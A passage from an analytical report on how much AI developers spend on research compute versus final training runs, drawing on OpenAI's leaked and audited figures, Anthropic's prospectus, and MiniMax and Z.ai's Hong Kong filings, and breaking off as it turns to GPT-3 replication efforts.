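Basic research is the least predictable item. In an interview on the technology podcast Core Memory, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that he and a colleague allocate computing by ranking about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every month or two. Some projects get no chips. Work on reasoning models did get them, and Chen said that OpenAI had bet on it more than two years earlier, when the idea was unpopular because existing methods were working well.

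In the same interview Chen said that exploration takes more computing than "training the actual artifact". This is the only confirmation from inside the company. It implies that final runs use less than half of research compute, but it doesn't establish that they use only a tenth, and Chen was also arguing that OpenAI does original research.

Denain and Wu later found that final runs also used a minority of research compute at two much smaller Chinese developers, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

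### Weak points in the estimate

The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. Epoch AI warned that they were not completely reliable, but thought the total was about right for a company with $3.7 billion in revenue and large losses.

Zitron later reported in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, citing leaked documents, that OpenAI's inference on Microsoft's cloud cost $3.76 billion in 2024, about twice the $1.8 billion in the investor documents. If the investor documents had the right total for compute but the wrong split between research and inference, research compute was closer to $3 billion than $5 billion, and final runs were about 16% of it. If the extra inference cost was on top of that total, final runs were still 9.6% of research compute.

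The two-year amortisation is a guess. If the $1 billion was all that OpenAI spent on the item in 2024, research compute was $4 billion and the share of final runs rises to 12%. If the period was four years, research compute was $7 billion and the share falls to just under 7%. Epoch AI considered the four-year case and said, correctly, that its conclusion would still hold. It is less clear that the yearly charge should be multiplied, because it can include some spending from earlier years. It is also odd for a company that rents its chips to have such a charge.

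The two figures also use different prices. Epoch AI priced the final runs at market rates, around $2 per chip-hour, but took the $5 billion from OpenAI's own bills. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) used the electrical power OpenAI had disclosed to estimate its fleet at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate between those dates, it supplied about 1.9 billion chip-hours in 2024. The total bill of $6.8 billion, including inference, then works out at about $3.60 per chip-hour.

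The gap could exist because the bills include storage and other services, because older chips cost more for the same work, or because the $6.8 billion figure is too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives some support to the last explanation. The reported spending implies about 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, while the power figures imply only 384,000, though the error ranges overlap.

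Counting chip-hours instead of dollars avoids the problem. The final runs in the table took about 220 million chip-hours. If research's share of OpenAI's chips matched its share of the compute bill, research used about 1.4 billion chip-hours, and the final runs were about 16% of that.

Denain and Wu point out that experiments get fewer FLOP from each chip-hour than final runs do, because chips sit idle between jobs, and jobs crash or need debugging. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, the 9.6% of the money that went to final runs would have bought nearly 18% of the FLOP. Multiplying the FLOP of a known final run by ten will therefore probably overestimate a developer's total computation. Final runs remain a minority after all these corrections, but most of the corrections raise their share above a tenth.

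### The audited accounts

In June 2026 the independent journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, a better source than investor projections. His article, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, more than its revenue in each year. People familiar with the matter confirmed the figures to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). Epoch AI's $480 million for final runs is about 6% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development spending.

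The 6% and the 9.6% are compatible because they have different denominators. Research and development in a company's accounts includes researchers' pay, usually with their shares, as well as data and other costs. Accounts also record the costs a company charges to a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI spent during the year. On the investor documents' numbers, the 2024 accounts would include $3 billion for training and only $1 billion for amortised research compute, leaving about $3.8 billion for staff and everything else.

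The 2025 accounts allow a rough check of that split. Of the $19.18 billion, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes this was mostly for training. If Microsoft's share was also 55% in 2024, it received about $4.3 billion for research and development, close to the $4 billion the investor documents imply. Final runs would then be about 11% of research compute. The match is encouraging, but the comparison assumes that OpenAI's mix of staff and computing did not change in a year when its spending more than doubled, and that it bought little research compute from anyone else.

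The accounts don't show how much inference OpenAI counted as research. Zitron's earlier documents put OpenAI's inference spending on Microsoft's cloud at $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025, but its payments to Microsoft for everything except research and development came to only about $6.6 billion for the whole year. Either the two sets of documents define inference differently, or OpenAI booked at least $2 billion of it as research. The second is plausible, since running models to write synthetic data or to generate attempts for reinforcement learning is inference done for research.

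The Decoder, citing TechCrunch, reported that Microsoft credits covered much of OpenAI's cost of training new models. The dollar value of a credit depends on the rate in the contract, and a newcomer paying cash could not expect to get the same computing for the same sum.

*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026. A prospectus could replace some of these inferences with published numbers, although it would not have to separate final runs from experiments.

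### GPT-5: a smaller run and a better model

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run very likely took less computing than GPT-4.5's, the first time a new GPT had used less than its predecessor. Earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times more than the one before. GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP on that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Yet GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

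Epoch AI's explanation is post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used a hundred times more computing for pre-training than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI estimated that a developer using them could cut pre-training about tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match a model that had needed $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI called the tenfold figure rough, because it came from limited data and varies with the test. The $200 million is also rough. It is about half the midpoint of Epoch AI's earlier ranges for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI suggests a cost slightly below $500 million in a footnote to the same article.

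OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size and got something better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, which cost more on a larger model. Competition added to the time pressure. Anthropic's smaller models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness there as "a big disaster". Many people had also expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt to build it. Larger models also cost more to run after release. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output.

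OpenAI's research effort grew even though the final run was smaller. Epoch AI expected the company's research compute to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and thought GPT-5 had probably taken more computing than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included. The audited accounts suggest the projection was, if anything, low, since research payments to Microsoft alone were $10.59 billion. An analyst who tracked only final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back in a year when its research and development spending rose two and a half times.

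GPT-5's run cost misleads a follower in a different way than GPT-4.5's does. A budget for the final run alone would leave out the experiments OpenAI ran to learn how to get so much from post-training. But part of that knowledge spread quickly. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

The 2024 ratio is also becoming harder to apply to later years. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, a tenth of the research spending would be $2.5 billion, about six times the estimated cost of the most expensive known run. Several large runs in one year could add up to that much, but it is at least as likely that final runs' share of research compute has fallen.

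## Anthropic: modest training runs and a fast-growing compute bill

Outsiders had to infer the size of OpenAI's final runs and work out its research spending from leaked documents, but Anthropic has disclosed some information about both. It published the prospectus for its initial public offering in October 2026. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Renting H100s for a 10^26 FLOP run would have cost about $257 million in autumn 2026, at 30% utilisation. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, enough to pay for such a run every two and a half days.

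### How large the runs were

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replies to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories set common limits on their models, based partly on how well the models predict text. Kaplan argued that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, and added that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high. Some models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, advanced the frontier.

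Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same points that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its rivals, although it could not see their data. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong reported that McCandlish had also confirmed that the totals include post-training. If the whole 10^26 FLOP ran at 10% utilisation, a plausible rate for reinforcement learning, the chips would cost about $770 million, or a week of Anthropic's third-quarter bill. A real run of that size should cost between this figure and the earlier one.

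The disclosure fits an earlier one from 2025, when Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, much like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison (2025) reproduced the note, in which the company also said that future models would be much bigger.

Some of them probably are. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models that Anthropic released, so the largest ones may have taken more computing, and it does not cover unreleased models. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement leaves room for larger runs behind Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models. His working figure for one of them was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would also cost about $770 million, this time at 30% utilisation. He raised the possibility that Anthropic made one of its smaller models partly by distillation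 from a larger one. If so, the smaller model's FLOP count leaves out much of the computing behind it, just as R1's $294,000 leaves out the cost of V3.

Nesov's own earlier estimate shows how outsiders came to overestimate training compute. He had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He assumed 120 training tokens per parameter and 650 billion active parameters, a size he had checked against the profit that Anthropic probably makes on each token. The six-FLOP rule then gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^26. After Kaplan's statement, he cut the size to 450 billion parameters and the ratio to 60 tokens, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of tokens rises with the number of parameters, so any error in the model's size affects the result twice. Neither set of inputs came from Anthropic, and the second is a guess that Nesov adjusted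 to fit Kaplan's statement.

### A bill that grows fourfold a year

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown by about four times a year, compared with three times at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). That spending was $433 million in 2023, $7.3 billion in 2025 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The prospectus lets us follow 2026 by quarter. The table's second-quarter figures come from its first public version, as reported by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus the second-quarter figures. Third-quarter revenue comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

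| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 71% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | just under 60% |

At 30% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost 1.4% of the nine-month total of about $18.9 billion, and ten such runs would cost 14%. Counting chips instead of dollars gives a similar picture. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, up from about 209,000 a year earlier. The 40,000 chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP run would be less than 4% of that fleet.

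### Research and serving

The quarterly totals combine the chips that Anthropic uses for research with those that run Claude for customers, without showing the split. Epoch AI found that most of the 2025 compute expense went to research and training. By its figures, Claude models on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute and brought in 20–25% of the revenue from running the models. If the rest of that revenue required as much compute per dollar, running Claude for customers would have taken 40–50% of all compute, leaving $3.7–4.4 billion of the 2025 total for research. The few tens of millions of dollars spent training Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be around 1% of that.

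The same reasoning doesn't work for 2026. Epoch AI considers gross margins of 40–80% plausible for Anthropic's earlier business, which means serving costs 20–60% of revenue. At those margins, serving would have cost $3.4 billion to $10.2 billion on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or between a third and all of the compute bill. A 60% margin would leave about $3 billion for research in the quarter. Serving probably took a larger share of compute than in 2025, since revenue per dollar of compute rose from about $0.60 to $1.70, but higher margins could explain some of that rise.

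Anthropic has published one measurement of how it divides its research compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026. In the week of 13–20 July, safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

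Neither number is the share that went to final runs, so neither can be compared with the estimate of a tenth for OpenAI. One week is also a small sample, because the shares would shift whenever a large run started or ended. Still, if research took half of the third-quarter bill and that week was typical, safety work alone used about $300 million of computing in the quarter, more than the 10^26 FLOP run would cost at pre-training efficiency.

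### Contracts, leases and chips

A rental-equivalent cost assumes that chips are available to rent when the run begins. Anthropic arranges for them years in advance, and these commitments are by far the largest figures in its prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The first year's obligations would pay for about 275 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

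Press figures from earlier versions are lower and differ from one another. From the 26 October version, Forlini reported $542–567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion. Forlini separately describes up to $120.5 billion for computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX through 2029 and $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that partners will set up and manage for Anthropic. Adding these to her range gives $788–813 billion, which probably explains the difference. Rijo reported $895.4 billion from an amendment in early November.

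Anthropic owes much of this money even if it has no use for the chips. These minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and are due only as the capacity arrives. Anthropic therefore bears nearly the same risk as a company that buys its own cluster, even though it will never own most of the hardware. The share sale would not cover even the first year. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at $70–78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees. It also had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so customers will have to pay for most of what it has promised.

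Lenders want long contracts because they lend against them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from wider use of TPUs, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the $24 billion that made up most of the protected debt, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. That difference in rates would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion, but it overstates the value of Broadcom's promise because the protected lenders also get their money back first. Five data centres to house the TPUs required another $15.2 billion of debt, and Google promised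 to cover part of the loss if the company renting the buildings defaulted.

Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. That is good evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about a newcomer, which would have to persuade a company like Broadcom or Google to back it or else pay the higher rate, if anyone would lend to it at all.

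Chip supply is another constraint, and money only partly removes it. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that the software for dividing work among them had taken "years of significant investment to build". One Amazon campus in Indiana gave it about 700,000 Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's main suppliers are also its competitors, and it warned in the prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports.

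### Staff

Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses when it broke down spending at three AI companies using press reports that predate the prospectus. The quarterly results do set an upper limit on staff costs. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion, so its operating expenses were about $10.6 billion. Compute accounted for $5.6 billion of that, leaving about $5 billion for everything else, including salaries and pay in shares. The same calculation gives a little under $8 billion for the third quarter, when the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

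Those sums also include sales, administration and the share of revenue that Anthropic pays to cloud companies for selling its models. That share was 8% of revenue in 2025, and at the same rate it would have been about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Staff therefore cost less than about $6.5 billion in the quarter, perhaps much less. But even a tenth of that would be two and a half times the rental price of the 10^26 FLOP run. The prospectus also records a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year, which is unrelated to the cost of making models. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's rising share price forced it to revalue some notes it had issued.

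### What a would-be equal could rent

Cloud companies owned nearly all the hardware Anthropic used at the end of 2025, so a developer can reach the frontier without owning a cluster. The 40,000 chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP run are also a tiny share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Much of the rest serves the businesses of Google, Meta and others. A run of this size also needs its chips on fast networks for three months without a break, so a newcomer would probably have to sign a contract for the whole period instead of paying by the hour. Still, large amounts of compute were for sale at short notice in 2026. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, which turned its profit into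 a loss.

Developers can rent chips, but not the methods that keep Anthropic's runs small. Nesov guesses that pre-training improvements that became available in 2026 make a given amount of computation go about three times as far. By his estimate, a developer with those methods could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, while one without them would need 3 × 10^26. The difference would cost roughly $500 million in chip rent on a single model. A follower that budgets for the leader's run but lacks the leader's methods will therefore have too little for its own final run, even before paying for experiments. If the methods spread, the follower gets them for almost nothing. That worries backslashN, because agreements to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters work less well when small clusters are enough.

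The contracts are different because much of the capacity exists to serve customers. A government or company that wanted one strong model for its own use would not need that capacity. It would also avoid Anthropic's mismatch between commitments it must honour for years and customers who can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). This objection is right, and $900.9 billion would be a very poor estimate of the price of entry.

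But it does not bring the price down to that of the final run. The $3.7–4.4 billion that Anthropic probably spent on research compute in 2025 excludes the cost of serving customers, and it is about fifteen times the cost of the $257 million run. Customers also help pay for the research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, after nearly $9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense. A follower that only wants the model saves the cost of serving but gives up the income from customers, along with the expected future revenue that persuaded lenders to pay for Anthropic's chips. It would have to find the research money elsewhere, such as from a parent company or a state.

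## MiniMax and Z.ai: what two followers' prospectuses show

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that train their own models on a small fraction of Anthropic's or OpenAI's budget, mostly with investors' money. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Z.ai on the 8th and MiniMax on the 9th, and had to publish prospectuses with audited accounts. Z.ai was the first developer of large models to list on any stock market, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. The prospectuses gave outsiders their first audited figures on what a follower spends, while estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are still guesswork.

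Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI and legally Knowledge Atlas Technology, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It earned nearly three-quarters of its 2025 revenue by installing its GLM models on customers' own machines. MiniMax makes text, speech and video models and sells them mainly through consumer apps, such as the video generator Hailuo AI and the chat app Talkie. Both companies spend several times their revenue on research and development. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $180 million on research and development. Z.ai had revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of that year and spent 1.6 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026).

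### How Epoch AI estimated the final runs

Epoch AI had estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute. Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai. They put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million, with 22.6% going to final runs, and Z.ai's at $216 million, with 12.3% going to final runs.

As in the OpenAI estimate, they compared a year of spending with the models released in the year that began one quarter later. For MiniMax, that meant spending from October 2024 to September 2025 and models released in calendar 2025. For Z.ai, it meant spending from July 2024 to June 2025 and models released from October 2024 to September 2025. They took each model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the developer had disclosed too little. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training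 once. They converted FLOP to dollars with the same ranges of utilisation and price as in the 10^26 FLOP example.

Each of the 50,000 simulated draws applied one utilisation and one price to all the models, because if chips were expensive or hard to use efficiently in 2025, that was probably true of every run. Separate draws for each model would let high guesses partly cancel low ones, making the total look more certain than it is. The margins from the shared draws are wide. MiniMax's share without its video models, for example, has a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, and uncertainty in price and utilisation alone would produce a spread about that wide.

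The two dollar totals don't seem to match the periods that Denain and Wu describe. MiniMax reported $140.6 million of cloud spending on training for calendar 2024 and $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025. Adding the last quarter of 2024 gives about $180 million for the stated twelve months, though that quarter's figure comes from subtracting an unaudited number from an audited one. The $141 million is therefore the 2024 figure. The 22.6% share for final runs, however, seems to be based on the right total. Excluding the video models lowers the share by about ten percentage points, and the main video model cost about $18 million, which implies a total of around $175 million. On that total, MiniMax's final runs cost about $40 million.

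Z.ai's total has the same problem. Its computing fees were 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 alone, or $160 million at the exchange rate that Denain and Wu use. A total of $216 million would leave only $56 million for the second half of 2024, when the company spent roughly 1.3 billion yuan on research and development. If computing took the same share of that spending as in the first half of 2025, the total for the stated period was nearly $300 million. It is unclear which total was used to calculate the 12.3%. If it was $216 million, the true share is closer to 9%.

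Z.ai's figure is also incomplete, because it covers only fees paid to outside suppliers. In 2024 the company got much of its computing equipment through leases, which it recorded as capital expenditure. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, that expenditure fell from 462 million yuan (about $64 million) in 2024 to 75 million in 2025 because the company had switched to buying computing as a service. Some of the growth in Z.ai's fees between the two years therefore comes from a change in bookkeeping. Counting part of the leased equipment as research would further reduce the share of final runs.

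### One video model

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute can't be estimated precisely from what MiniMax has disclosed. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. The median is about 40% of what MiniMax spent on final runs. They considered that share reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of revenue and companies tend to spend more on training models that matter commercially. Revenue is weak support for the estimate, since a company sets a training budget before it knows what the model will earn.

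Assuming MiniMax's other final runs cost about $22 million, final runs would account for 15% of its research compute spending if Hailuo 02 cost $5 million, and about 40% if it cost $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family gives about 12%, close to Z.ai's share and not far above OpenAI's. Denain and Wu regard 12% as a lower bound because they removed the video models' final runs but could not remove the experiments behind them. If a third of MiniMax's research compute went to video, in line with video's share of revenue, final runs would account for about 18% of the rest.

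### Spending on staff

The prospectuses also report spending on computing and staff pay separately, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not done. The MiniMax column below comes from the company's own accounts. The other two columns use Epoch AI's breakdown, which relied on press reports for Anthropic.

| Spending | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
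| Research compute | $142 million (50%) | $183 million (59%) | $4.1 billion (42%) |
| Computing to serve customers | $38 million (13%) | $9 million (3%) | $2.7 billion (28%) |
| Staff, including share awards | $50 million (18%) | $72 million (23%) | not separated |
| Everything else | $52 million (18%) | $48 million (15%) | $2.9 billion, including staff (30%) |
| Total | $283 million | $312 million | $9.7 billion |

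Epoch AI's total for MiniMax is $314 million. The $31 million gap matches the company's investment gains and other income for the period, which Epoch AI seems to have added to the expenses by mistake. Epoch AI's research figure for Z.ai is $23 million higher than the computing fees that Caixin Global reported, perhaps because it includes equipment charges.

MiniMax's largest cost outside computing and staff was $36 million for promotion, which a follower that wanted only a model could do without. MiniMax spent $180 million on research and development in those nine months, of which 79% went to computing and 19% to research staff, including their share awards. In 2022, when the company was starting out, more than half went to staff and 39% to computing. Salaries take up the largest share of a developer's research spending at the beginning, before it has much computing to pay for.

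In later accounts, staff made up between 15% and 30% of operating costs. Z.ai's figure was 30% in its audited results for 2025, but about 20% without share awards, which rose from 24 million yuan to 558 million that year. MiniMax's was 15% in the first half of 2026, down from 18% a year earlier, according to unaudited figures in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

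Little of this is known for the leaders. On Epoch AI's figures, staff made up at most 30% of Anthropic's 2025 spending, since that share also includes other costs. Cottier and colleagues put staff at 29–49% of development cost for four earlier models, but they priced computing at amortised cost, whereas MiniMax and Z.ai mostly rent. At rental prices, which are about double the amortised ones in their study, staff would make up roughly 17–32%. MiniMax's 19% is within that range, so there is no good evidence that followers spend a smaller share on staff.

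MiniMax and Z.ai pay each person less than leading American labs do. Z.ai's staff costs for 2025, including share awards, came to about $173,000 per permanent employee. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If MiniMax had paid its researchers twice as much in the first nine months of 2025, its research and development would have cost about a fifth more. A newcomer hiring in California should expect to spend more on staff than these accounts suggest, though computing would still be the main cost.

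### The argument for skipping experiments

If most research compute goes on finding out what works, a follower might be able to let the leader pay for that. The argument has three steps:

1. Developers run experiments to learn which ideas work at scale.
2. What the leader learns soon reaches other developers.
3. A follower can therefore skip most of the experiments and spend little more than the price of the final run.

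The first step is largely true, but as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, some new methods take a great deal of computing to develop because researchers have to train large models, while others take very little. A follower saves far more computing by copying the first kind. Even with a perfect recipe, it would still have to pay for most of its synthetic data, trial runs and crashed runs. Z.ai also has to adapt its software to Chinese-made chips, which American leaders have little reason to do.

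There is good evidence for the second step. Researchers publish, talk to each other and change employers, and outsiders can study a released model's behaviour or train on its output. Sometimes it's enough to know that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute.

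Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that such leaks could make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing power. A follower that learns of a new method still has to work out the details and then train a model, perhaps for three months, while the leader keeps improving. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly those that publish their models. These are good reasons to think that a follower will stay behind the frontier, but they have little bearing on the cost of matching an existing capability, since a follower with that aim loses nothing when the leader improves.

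Denain and Wu tested the third step against the accounts. If followers skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than of a leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction, at 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%, and Anthropic has accused it of copying from Claude on a large scale. But MiniMax's result depends on Hailuo 02, and Z.ai, at 12.3%, doesn't clearly fit. Denain and Wu rightly conclude that three companies with wide margins of error can't settle the matter. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes more firmly that leaks have not removed the need to experiment, noting that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

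That conclusion is true of these two companies but doesn't show what a follower needs. MiniMax and Z.ai want to sell products and, in some areas, to lead, so they test their own ideas. A developer that only wanted to copy one existing model might spend far less on experiments, but neither prospectus describes such a developer.

The size of the experiment budgets is more informative than the shares. For every dollar spent on final runs, MiniMax spent about $3.40 on other research compute, Z.ai about $7.10 and OpenAI about $9.40. MiniMax's final runs cost about a twelfth as much as OpenAI's, and its other research compute about a thirtieth as much. MiniMax therefore avoided most of the leader's spending on experiments, but its models were less capable and the OpenAI figures are for an earlier year.

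MiniMax's total research compute cost 4.4 times as much as its final runs, and Z.ai's cost about eight times as much. Company-wide ratios should be somewhat higher than the 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a single model, but doubling the cost of a follower's final run probably still gives too small a budget.

Both companies have since raised their spending. MiniMax's research and development cost $297 million in the first half of 2026, more than the $253 million it cost in all of 2025, and the company attributed the increase mainly to cloud computing for training. But its founder, Yan Junjie, told analysts that success depends less on capital or computing power than on how fast models improve, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan, about $300 million, in the same six months, a third more than a year earlier,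 according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Its listing raised about 4.5 billion yuan before costs, enough for roughly a year of research at that rate.

### What Hailuo 02 cost

These ratios describe whole companies. Forecasters usually want the cost of one model, and they can't get it from company accounts because much of the research serves several models at once. If MiniMax's engineers make its training software faster, the text, speech and video models all benefit. Accountants call this a joint cost, like the crude oil that a refinery makes into both petrol and diesel.

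According to its accounts, MiniMax spent about $180 million on research compute in the twelve months to September 2025. If Hailuo 02's final run cost $18 million and the other final runs together cost $22 million, $140 million is left. Some of that must have gone to video alone or to text alone, but MiniMax gives no breakdown, so the example below treats all of it as shared. The cost of Hailuo 02 then depends on how the $140 million is divided.

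| Rule | Hailuo 02's part of the shared $140 million | Total for Hailuo 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | none | $18 million |
| Divide by revenue (Hailuo earned 32.7%) | $46 million | $64 million |
| Divide by cost of final runs (Hailuo 02 took 45%) | $63 million | $81 million |
| All shared research | $140 million | $158 million |

The first figure is what MiniMax would have saved by cancelling the run once the research was finished. The last is what the model would have cost if MiniMax had made nothing else but still needed all the research. Both are useful, but applying either rule to every model gives the wrong total. The first rule gives $40 million for the company's models, less than a quarter of what it spent. The last gives $320 million for video and everything else, nearly twice what it spent.

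Under the two middle rules, the models' costs add up to $180 million, but both rules are conventions. Splitting the money in proportion to revenue would assign a model a lower cost if it sold badly. Splitting it in proportion to the cost of final runs depends on the uncertain estimate for Hailuo 02, and the ends of Denain and Wu's interval would put that model's total between about $33 million and $126 million. Any "full cost" of DeepSeek-V3 would also need such a rule.

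Charging each year's research to that year's models also makes those models look too expensive when spending is growing quickly, because some of the spending is for later models. Research from 2024 went into the models of 2025, and some of the 2025 research will have gone into MiniMax M3, released in 2026.

A company's total spending to date can be counted without deciding how to divide it among models. From 2022 to September 2025, MiniMax spent about $450 million on research and development, including $334 million on computing. That total is a better starting point than the cost of any one run for estimating what a newcomer would need to spend to reach the same position, with text, speech and video models and a team able to build the next ones. The total is about eleven times what MiniMax's final runs cost in the last of those years. A newcomer could spend less, because some of the money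 went to dead ends it could avoid and some to research it could now read about for free.

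## Replicating GPT-2 and GPT-3: projects that published their whole effort

The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai can't show what a developer would spend just to match an existing model. Better evidence comes from teams that tried to match two early OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Some of these teams published records of the whole effort, including the failures.

### Who matched GPT-3, and how long it took

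OpenAI's May 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI kept the model and the training code private. Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced how other developers caught up. It found that by September 2022, a range of developers had trained twelve models of the same type using at least 10^23 FLOP each, about a third of GPT-3's total.

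| Model | Developer | Announced |
|---|---|---|
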